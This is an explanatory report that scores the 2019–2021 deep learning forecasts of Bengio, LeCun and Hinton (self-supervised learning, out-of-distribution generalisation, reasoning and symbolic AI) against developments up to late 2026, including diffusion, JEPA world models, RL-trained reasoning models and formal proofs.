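# The deep learning forecasts of Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2019–2021, and how they turned out

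## What did Bengio, LeCun and Hinton predict in 2019 and 2021?

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing by people in the field, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning is a way of building software from neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple connected units. A computer adjusts the connections, example by example, until the network produces the right output. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards the prize, credited the three with making such networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). At the time of the award, Hinton was at Google and the University of Toronto, LeCun at Facebook and New York University, and Bengio at the University of Montreal. In 1986, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had shown that a network can find useful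 features in data by itself through backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each connection contributes to an error. LeCun had developed the convolutional networks that became standard for images. Bengio had introduced learned lists of numbers to represent the meanings of words, and his group had produced an early form of attention, the central mechanism in today's language models.

Their award lectures dealt partly with what deep learning still could not do. Hinton and LeCun spoke in Phoenix on 23 June 2019 at FCRC, a week of joint computing conferences. Their lectures were titled "The Deep Learning Revolution" and "The Deep Learning Revolution: The Sequel" (ACM, *Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun Deliver Turing Lecture at FCRC 2019*, 2019). Bengio gave his lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, on 23 September at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in Germany. The three used that title again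 for a joint paper in the ACM's magazine in July 2021. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) named three weaknesses of the technology and several possible cures. The three later disagreed in public about whether AI is dangerous. Their lectures and paper amount to a set of forecasts, and by December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence to check them against.

### The terms they used

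Most of deep learning's successes before 2019 came from supervised learning, in which people label examples with the right answer and training adjusts the network until its answers match. After training on thousands of photographs labelled "dog" or "cat", the network can label new ones. Labelling takes a lot of human work. When Hinton's students almost halved the error rate in the 2012 ImageNet object recognition contest, they relied on more than a million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected.

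Reinforcement learning works without labels but requires many trials. A program acts, receives a reward when the result is good, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn rewards. In *Yan Le Cun Turing Award Lecture 2019*, LeCun (2019) gave the example of a car that has to run off a cliff many times before it stops doing so. He also said that a machine needed the equivalent of 80 hours of play to reach a level at Atari games that a person reaches in about 15 minutes, some 20 million games to become superhuman at Go, and 200 years of play to match people on a single StarCraft map.

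In self-supervised learning, a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as a missing word in "she put the kettle on to make some tea", so nobody has to label anything. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton argued that this gives the network far more information to learn from than labels or rewards do. A label that picks one of N categories carries at most log₂(N) bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 categories, and a reward also carries only a few. Images, sound and video carry vastly more, and a network that must predict the missing part can learn from all of it. LeCun also used a related calculation from Hinton. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain must set about 10⁵ connections per second, and only the senses provide information that fast.

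Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, before a model is adapted to particular tasks. It is usually self-supervised. For example, a network might learn to fill in missing words across a huge body of text, and then need only a few thousand labelled film reviews to learn to distinguish positive from negative ones.

The network that researchers pretrain on text is usually a transformer, a design from 2017. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. For every word, the transformer calculates how well that word matches the others in the passage, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the words' vectors into a new one. Many layers repeat this step. Hinton illustrated it in Phoenix with the word "may", whose first vector is a blend of the auxiliary verb and the month. If "the 13th" is next to it, the next vector moves towards the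 month. A Chinese translation of the whole event, *Geoffrey Hinton 與 Yann LeCun,2018 年 ACM A.M. Turing Award 演講「深度學習革命」* (2019), includes the example.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished system 1 tasks, which people do immediately and without effort, such as recognizing a friend's face, from system 2 tasks, which take deliberate steps, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Out-of-distribution generalization means doing well on cases unlike those in the training data. A network trained only on sunny roads has to do this in a snowstorm. Much of machine learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases (the "iid" assumption, for independent and identically distributed). Bengio, LeCun and Hinton called this assumption unrealistic because the world keeps changing, partly through the actions of people and other agents. Humans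 cope with change far better. Someone who has never left Earth can recombine things they already know to imagine driving a vehicle on the moon.

### Who claimed what

LeCun made the plainest forecast, which was that self-supervised learning would bring a new revolution, "at least that's my prediction". He borrowed a slogan for it from the computer vision researcher Alyosha Efros, "the revolution will not be supervised". LeCun pointed out that babies learn by about nine months, mostly by watching, that unsupported objects fall, and he compared intelligence to a cake in which self-supervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry.

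LeCun also explained why video is harder to predict than text. A network can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but it can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a pen standing on its end can fall in any direction, a network trained to minimize its average error predicts a blur of all the directions. LeCun proposed giving the network an extra input, called a latent variable, so that each setting of it produces one sharp, plausible future. He connected this to energy-based models, which give low scores to continuations that fit what came before and high scores to those that don't. He demonstrated the approach with a simulated car that learned to drive from overhead video of a highway, without interacting with the real world. The car failed at first because it steered into situations where its predictions were useless, and his team had to add a penalty for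 entering them.

In the slides for the Heidelberg lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio (2019) wrote that networks pick up "superficial" clues and so remain vulnerable outside their training conditions. Douglas (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Modeling the Brain's Behavior*, a report from the day after, reproduced a slide showing a system that mistakes a dog for an ostrich after a change that would fool no human. Bengio proposed that networks represent the world in terms of facts and what causes what, so that they would need to revise only a few parameters when conditions changed. When a person closes their eyes, for example, many pixels in a photograph change, but only one fact about the person does. Bengio also wanted to bridge system 1 and system 2 with a design that was "all neural".

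That phrase was aimed at symbolic AI, the older approach, in which researchers wrote knowledge down as symbols and applied hand-made rules of inference to them. Hinton was harsher. He argued in Phoenix that machine translation should have been the ideal task for symbolic methods, since its input and output are both symbols, yet the best systems used large vectors in between. He conceded that networks could not yet reason, but he thought that applying rules to bare symbols was a hopeless way to achieve reasoning because it leaves out the content. He suggested "fast weights", temporary changes in connection strength that would serve as short-term memory, so that a network could break off to process a relative clause and then resume the main sentence.

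The three showed the same division of interests in February 2020, when they all spoke at the AAAI conference in New York. According to AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020), LeCun talked about self-supervised learning and Bengio about system 2. Hinton presented capsules, groups of units meant to recognize an object from its parts from any viewpoint. LeCun also said that the supposed limits of deep learning are really the limits of supervised learning, a more optimistic diagnosis than the one the three published in 2021.

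Hinton and LeCun differed in emphasis on scaling, which means using more parameters, data and computation without changing the method. In a joint interview with *Communications of the ACM*, Hinton said that the technology "automatically gets better" with more data and a faster computer. LeCun was frustrated that people asked whether scaling was all it would take. "We need new paradigms," he said. The 2021 paper is compatible with both views, and its list of claims draws on all three authors.

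| Claim | Source | Whose it was |
|---|---|---|
| The next revolution in AI will not be supervised | LeCun's 2019 lecture | LeCun; the slogan is Efros's |
| Scaling alone cannot cure "fundamental deficiencies" | *Deep Learning for AI*, 2021 | All three; LeCun had said it most bluntly |
| Current methods waste labelled data and trials | LeCun's 2019 lecture; *Deep Learning for AI*, 2021 | LeCun first, then all three |
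| Changed conditions break current systems | Bengio's Heidelberg lecture; *Deep Learning for AI*, 2021 | Bengio first, then all three |
| Deep learning for system 2 tasks is "still in its infancy" | *Deep Learning for AI*, 2021 | All three; mainly Bengio's subject |
| Neural networks will reach the aims of symbolic AI without its methods | Hinton's 2019 lecture; Bengio's Heidelberg lecture; *Deep Learning for AI*, 2021 | Hinton and Bengio, then all three |

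Some of these predictions are weaker than they look in a table. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton noted that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. They expected further growth to improve existing systems "a lot", but denied that it would be enough. In the paper, they expressed the claim about symbolic AI only as a wish: "We would like to design neural networks which can do all these things". Bengio was firmer in the accompanying video. TechTalks' *The future of deep learning, according to its pioneers* quotes him responding to people who think that some problems will force a return to the symbolic approach with "our work suggests otherwise." In the same coverage, Hinton expected "radically new ideas" but did not say what they might be.

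### The scoring rule

Few of these forecasts include a date and none includes a probability, so they can't be graded the usual way, by comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happened. This report scores each forecast's diagnosis (the weakness) separately from its remedy (the method proposed to fix it), because a forecaster could identify a real problem but back the wrong solution. The possible verdicts for each part are right, partly right, wrong and not scorable.

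A diagnosis is right if the weakness was real and larger versions of the same method did not remove it. A remedy is right if the proposed method was mainly responsible for removing the weakness. "Partly right" applies to a claim that held in one area but failed in another, such as text but not video, or to a remedy that helped alongside something nobody had proposed. "Not scorable" applies when the wording would fit almost any outcome or the evidence is missing. Diagnoses are tested against larger models because several of them only describe the field at the time. For example, later events could not disprove the claim that system 2 work was in its infancy in 2021, but they could disprove the accompanying view that bigger models alone would not bring it to maturity.

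In the Phoenix lecture, LeCun said that deep learning would probably affect "if not revolutionize radiology in the next few years". He described networks that outline organs in medical images and check mammograms for breast cancer. He also described a project that shortened MRI scans, which take 20 minutes to an hour, by reconstructing images of essentially the same quality from less data. He said such tools would not put radiologists out of work and would probably "make the job more interesting".

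The remark makes several predictions that can succeed or fail separately, though it names no weakness of deep learning and proposes no cure for one. The forecast of change is partly right. By the mid-2020s radiologists were using AI as an aid to their workflow, according to the *Geoffrey Hinton* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, but that is hardly a revolution. The forecast about jobs is right. According to the same entry, the number of practising radiologists in the United States is growing and the profession is still short of staff. The archive is a weak source, and an official count would be better, but its account agrees with what Hinton has since conceded. Whether the work became more interesting cannot be scored.

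In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". That forecast was wrong. According to a summary on CEOInterviews, a site that publishes interview transcripts, Hinton has since accepted this and given two reasons: he had not fully understood what radiologists do, and demand for health care is elastic, so people get more scans when reading them becomes cheaper. Hinton and LeCun had been looking at the same kind of network, but their forecasts differed because they had different views about hospitals.

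## Did self-supervised learning become the main way machines learn?

LeCun's forecast came true for text and partly came true for images and video. None of the three had discussed the method that made the most progress on LeCun's favourite example, predicting what happens next in a video.

### The cake and the arithmetic behind it

LeCun introduced his cake analogy before his award lecture, at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016, according to Synced (2019). At that time the sponge represented "unsupervised learning", the broader term for learning without labels. In February 2019 he changed it to self-supervised learning and left the icing (supervised learning) and the cherry (reinforcement learning) unchanged.

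The proportions of the cake come from counting bits, and the log₂(N) limit on labels also applies to other training signals. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that language models process.

| Training signal | Possible answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a photograph | 1,000 classes | about 10 bits per photograph |
| Next token in a text | 50,000 tokens | about 15.6 bits per token |
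| Pass-or-fail reward | 2 | 1 bit per attempt |

The gap in practice is much wider than 10 bits against 15.6, because every token in a text is a new target and nobody has to label it. A million labelled photographs carry at most 10 million bits, the same maximum as about 640,000 tokens of text, or roughly five novels. Rewards carry even less information than the table suggests. A program that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets only about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, because nearly every result is an expected failure.

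These figures are upper limits, and predictable text falls well below them. If a network gives "tea" a 50% chance after "she put the kettle on to make some", the word supplies one bit. Useful and useless information also count equally, which turned out to matter a great deal for video.

When Hinton and LeCun spoke in Phoenix, Hinton joked that there were three kinds of learning algorithm but that the third, reinforcement learning, didn't work very well. LeCun was more careful and said that machines would probably need all three kinds, though mainly the self-supervised kind. Reinforcement learning has since taken on a larger role, because developers now rely on it to produce reasoning models, but they still apply it to pretrained models.

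### Text

Every leading language model starts with self-supervised pretraining on text. AMI Labs has little reason to exaggerate the success of this approach, since LeCun started the company to build an alternative to language models. Yet in a March 2026 statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), the company called self-supervised prediction "astonishingly successful" for language.

By June 2019, this prediction required little foresight. Google had released BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, the previous October. LeCun told the audience in Phoenix that the method had become standard over the past year and had already been a revolution in language processing. So for text, he was predicting that a trend would continue. His 2016 version of the cake analogy deserves more credit because it came before both BERT and the transformer, although it named no method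 or date.

All three also missed the form the success would take. *Deep Learning for AI* described pretraining on text as a way to extract good vectors for "downstream tasks", meaning that someone would train a further stage for each job. GPT-3 had appeared a year earlier and could do many jobs from an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Models of that kind, which predict the next token, became dominant. Under the scoring rule, both halves of the forecast are still right for text, because labelled data was a real bottleneck and self-supervised pretraining removed it.

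LeCun had hoped for more than that. Eye on AI (2019), a podcast that interviewed him four days before the lecture, reported that he believed self-supervised learning would lead to human-level intelligence in machines. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he told a conference in Paris in July 2026 that language models would not get there. He still believed in self-supervised learning but thought the industry should apply it to video instead of text.

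### Images and the problem of the blur

In 2019 LeCun conceded that filling in missing parts of pictures had worked far less well than filling in missing words. Progress on images came from training networks to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops of one dog photo. Meta's DINO models are trained this way. DINOv3, released in August 2025, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. It scored around 88% on ImageNet, roughly a point behind the best models trained on images with captions.

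Captions are the main difficulty in judging the forecast for images. People wrote them for their own purposes, so they are not labels in the old sense, but they are still human descriptions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested several models by freezing each one and training a small classifier on its features. On ImageNet, SigLIP2, which learned from captioned images, scored 88.0% and the label-free DINOv2 scored 86.1%. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognizing movements in video, their own label-free video model scored 77.3% and SigLIP2 scored 49.9%. The models were trained on different data, so these results compare whole systems rather than training methods. They suggest that learning without human descriptions works almost as well for recognizing objects and, when the training data is video, much better for recognizing motion.

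Generating the next part of a video is harder than recognizing what is in it. In a simplified version of LeCun's falling pen example, the pen lands on the left (−1) or the right (+1) with equal odds. If a network predicts position y, its expected squared error is ½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)², which equals y² + 1. The error is lowest at y = 0, where it is 1, while predicting the right gives an error of 2. Training to minimize this error therefore favors the average of the two outcomes, which never happens, over an answer that is correct half the time. In a video, the average looks like a transparent pen lying in both directions at once.

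Text avoids this problem because its vocabulary is small enough to list, whereas a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. This is why Bengio, LeCun and Hinton wrote in 2021 that representing the range of plausible continuations was "essentially an unsolved problem".

### The proposed cures and the one that worked

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton discussed several solutions. Contrastive training teaches an energy-based model to give real examples lower scores, called energies, and false examples higher ones. A video can be wrong in far too many ways to cover them all, so the false examples must be chosen carefully. Generative adversarial networks, which the three researchers called "somewhat tricky to optimize", train a second network to produce convincing false examples. Variational auto-encoders compress an image into a short code with noise added,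 then rebuild the image from that code.

In the abstract for his 2020 talk at ICLR's *Reflections from the Turing Award Winners*, LeCun said contrastive methods required a great deal of computation. He favoured energy-based models with a latent variable whose capacity is limited during training. Without a limit, the variable could contain the whole answer, and the network could make its prediction without using the past.

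Diffusion worked. Researchers add random noise to real images or clips and train a network to recover the original. To generate something new, a program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The training usually still uses squared error, the same measure that causes the blur. With the pen, if a noisy reading is x and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best guess at the true position is tanh(x/σ²). For a reading of 0.5 and heavy noise (σ = 2), that gives 0.12, close to the useless average. For the same reading and light noise (σ = 0.5), it gives 0.96, almost fully to the right. Each step moves only part of the way towards the current guess, so a small random lean at the start grows into one definite outcome, and a different start can lead to a different one.

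Diffusion models are closely linked to energy-based models. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain in a footnote to their 2021 paper that an energy corresponds to a negative log probability. A diffusion network removes noise by moving downhill on this energy landscape, defined for data with noise added. The network learns the slope without calculating the energy, so nobody has to choose false examples. The starting noise also serves the purpose LeCun intended for his latent variable. Diffusion also fits the three researchers' definition of self-supervised learning, which covers predicting "masked or corrupted" parts of data. Their paper left it out, although Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel had published an influential version for images in June 2020.

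A second approach turns video into something like text. A network replaces each small patch of a clip with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of a few thousand patterns, and a transformer then predicts the entries one after another, with a probability for each. Some systems combine the two approaches. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li of ImageNet co-founded, describes a model that uses diffusion to generate what comes next from everything before it, and produces up to a minute of high-resolution video.

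The diagnosis was right, because larger networks trained to predict a single answer with squared error would have kept producing blurs. The proposed remedy was partly right. Latent variables and energies appear in the mathematics of diffusion, and many video generators work on codes from an auto-encoder, but the decisive training method was not among those proposed. Most generators also learn from captioned clips, so human descriptions are part of the training here too.

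### LeCun's own route

LeCun's answer by then was to stop predicting pixels. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), a report on his talk at a computer vision conference in September, reports that he dismissed pixel prediction as a false problem. This is in tension with the argument from bits, because video is rich in bits largely due to details such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and LeCun now wants networks to discard most of that detail.

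The design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the visible parts of a video into features, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden parts, so the network can leave out whatever is unpredictable. Training can collapse if the encoder gives every video the same features, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. In V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues prevented this by taking the target features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then froze it. They then trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how a robot arm's actions would change the features, using under 62 hours of video of the arm and data on its movements.

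The robot gets a picture of the goal. The system tries many actions in the model, picks the one whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal picture, carries it out and plans again. The team tested it on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They first compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations.

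| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The second model compared with V-JEPA 2-AC was Cosmos, a diffusion model that generates video. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos never picked up and placed either object, while V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Planning one action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC.

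That is good evidence that predicted features are useful for planning, and weaker evidence that they beat pixels. With only ten trials, one lucky grasp raises a score by ten points. For the pick-and-place tasks, the system needed pictures of intermediate goals, and the team tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. As far as the team knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, also describes methods that reduce the computation in pixel-based systems by taking features from inside a video generator without producing the full video.

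LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company's most substantial technical result so far addresses the way small prediction errors add up over long plans. In *H-JEPA* (2026), which LeCun co-supervised, Zhang, Terver and colleagues stacked several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a rough route and passes the first step to the level below as a goal. When a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze from camera images, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and took less computation. The top level retained information about the robot's location but lost information about its legs, as the theory predicts.

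The gains were uneven. Adding a fourth level lowered the maze success rate to 63%. In a block-pushing task, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train them. Higher levels discarded little detail in the manipulation tasks, where fast and slow changes are less distinct. For real robots, the team tested planning only against recorded video.

Progress elsewhere has come partly from methods LeCun has been cool about. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), working at Meta rather than AMI Labs, used ordinary scaling, training JEPA predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as computation increased, and only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping something. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) added a component that proposes actions and is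 trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. It reported a rise from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact.

The problem that first caused LeCun's simulated car to fail in 2019 persists. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up to H-JEPA from November, lists the same fault in the newer planner, which can drift into regions unlike its training data, and adds that a bad plan at the top level can misdirect every level below. JEPA is a promising research programme with small results on robots, but it remains unproven as a replacement for today's dominant methods.

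### Learning from little data

In their 2021 paper, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton complained that machines need far more examples than people do. Self-supervised learning dealt with the shortage of labels but greatly increased the amount of data used for training. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens. The organizers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so Llama 3 had more than 100,000 times as much language.

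LeCun replies that words are the wrong thing to count. He usually estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerves, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much as all the text in Llama 3's training set, or somewhat more. On this view, children learn from plenty of data, and from a better source than text. But children who are born blind also learn to talk and to reason about the world, so sight cannot be the whole explanation. Video is also highly repetitive, and LeCun's own designs discard most of it.

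V-JEPA 2 is the best support for the promise. It was trained on 62 hours of robot data, or about 23,000 recorded movements, while Octo was trained on more than a million. Using so little robot data depended on first training the model on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake.

LeCun's example of human efficiency was driving, which most people learn in about 20 hours with hardly any accidents. He attributed this to the model of the physical world they already have. In the same lecture he warned that full autonomy was "not as easy as people thought initially", and he was right. By 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling rides in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel, but its fleet had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by the middle of 2025. A learner covers perhaps 600 miles in 20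 hours. Comparing the two figures overstates the gap, because most of Waymo's miles were driven for service rather than training, but the cars also depend on laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and remote staff who can advise them when they get stuck.

Machines can now drive, but nobody has yet taught one to do it in 20 hours. LeCun's proposed solution, a car that learns mainly by watching others drive, is still at the research stage. In October 2026, French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) described a new study that tested existing JEPA models on driving and found gaps in them.

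## Did reasoning and unfamiliar situations need more than larger models?

Larger models did not learn to reason reliably until they were also trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method that Hinton and LeCun had both rated poorly. This worked on ordinary transformers, without the new kinds of network that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had in mind. The record on unfamiliar situations is more mixed, because models now cope with far more of them but have also seen far more during training.

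### What "scaling alone" could mean

In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described GPT-3 and two chatbots that kept improving as they grew, then wrote that some deficiencies "cannot be overcome by scaling alone". This most naturally means that more of the same pretraining would not be enough. But people also use "scaling" for more computation of any kind, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking before an answer, which would make the claim much bolder.

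The claim about pretraining became easier to test in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and the figure ignores any reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own record. Kaplan also set OpenAI's losses beside scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

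| Model | Reasoning model? | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | about 0.90 | 149 |

Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a 10-point lead over GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's, and suspects this is because the two companies adopted reasoning training at different times.

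So the claim about pretraining is right for reasoning. It might look weaker if the test began today, because progress in pretraining has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Nobody has published a test of one of the newest models on hard mathematics after pretraining alone.

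The bolder claim is harder to score. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress (better methods) has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so these models used at most about 300 times as much computation. That is a large increase, but smaller than outsiders had assumed. This evidence supports the three authors' claim as a description of what happened, but it can't show that more computation alone would have failed. Many better methods only reduce the computation needed for training, so older methods with enough computation could in principle have produced the same result. No one has run 2021 methods with that much computation, so this version of the claim can't be scored.

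### How a reasoning model learns

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek published the first detailed description of how to train a leading reasoning model. Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a transformer with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They gave it math and programming problems and asked it to write out its reasoning before its answer, without showing it how to reason.

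For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 for example. A simple program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. (DeepSeek also rewarded the right layout.) Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The computer adjusts the network's connections to make every word in the correct answers slightly more likely and every word in the wrong ones slightly less likely. Then the model tries new problems. Because nobody marks the individual steps, a good step in a wrong answer also becomes less likely. Useful habits come to predominate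 only after training on many problems.

DeepSeek tested this version, called R1-Zero, on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high school students. During training, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers, accuracy reached 86.7%. The answers also grew from hundreds of words to thousands, and the model began rechecking its earlier steps without being told to.

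R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable worked solutions and then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples. R1 scored 79.8%.

The recipe depends heavily on pretraining. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 1.6% chance of getting at least one right in 16 tries, and a lucky guess would teach it nothing useful. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, which reached only 47.0%. The same model reached 72.6% when the researchers trained it on solutions written by R1.

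### The verdict on reinforcement learning

Hinton's joke that reinforcement learning didn't work very well now looks wrong. LeCun's cake analogy was more accurate because it puts pretraining before reinforcement learning, and R1 shows why the reverse order would fail. But the analogy makes reinforcement learning only the cherry, which is far too small. According to xAI, Grok 4 (2025) used about as much computation in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

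How much reinforcement learning adds is still in dispute. Pachocki argues that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found support for this in open models. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but with hundreds of tries per problem, the plain pretrained models solved more of the problems at least once. In those experiments, reinforcement learning mainly made rare successes common, which is still very useful to people who need one correct answer and can't tell which of 200 attempts is right.

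The 2021 complaint that reinforcement learning needs "far too many trials" was right. A pass-or-fail result still carries very little information, and training still takes huge numbers of attempts. LeCun was also right that learning by prediction first would reduce the number of trials needed. But he and Hinton underestimated how much reinforcement learning could achieve once a pretrained model could occasionally succeed.

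### Search in the style of AlphaGo

In their 2021 paper, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton asked whether quick, intuitive networks could guide slower planning, perhaps as they do in AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo searches a tree of possible moves. One network suggests moves and another, the value function, estimates who is winning, so the program can ignore most of the tree.

DeepSeek tried something similar and gave up. A Go player has a few hundred legal moves at most, whereas a language model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens at every step. When the researchers limited the number of branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a network to judge a half-finished argument. They thought search could still help a trained model find answers, but they could not use it to keep improving the model.

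Google DeepMind's AlphaProof succeeded with search in a more favorable setting. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step against fixed logical rules. After each step, Lean returns exactly what remains to be proved, so AlphaProof always has complete information about its current position, much as AlphaGo does in a game of Go. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

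A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35, reaching gold level, with answers written in ordinary mathematical prose. The paper's suggestion was partly right. Guided search was powerful where software could check each step, but the general advance in reasoning came from R1's simpler method, in which the model writes whole answers and is rewarded for good ones.

### The Riemann hypothesis

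The clearest sign of this progress came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in such predictions never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million.

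Alpöge released the proof in Lean, as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes an independent check at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a separately written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million declarations. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a Lean-verified proof of another old conjecture in the same week, that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ.

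The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had done it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the work needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to fields such as medicine or business, where nothing comparable can check an answer. He gives the proof's length as 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge made that number up as a joke and that the real length is about 60,000.

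Marcus is right about Alpöge's part. Alpöge chose the approach and saw which simpler problem to imitate, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. An earlier result suggests that expert guidance is not always necessary. In August, Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner, whose contribution was mostly encouragement, told it to keep going, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, though it did not prove the hypothesis itself.

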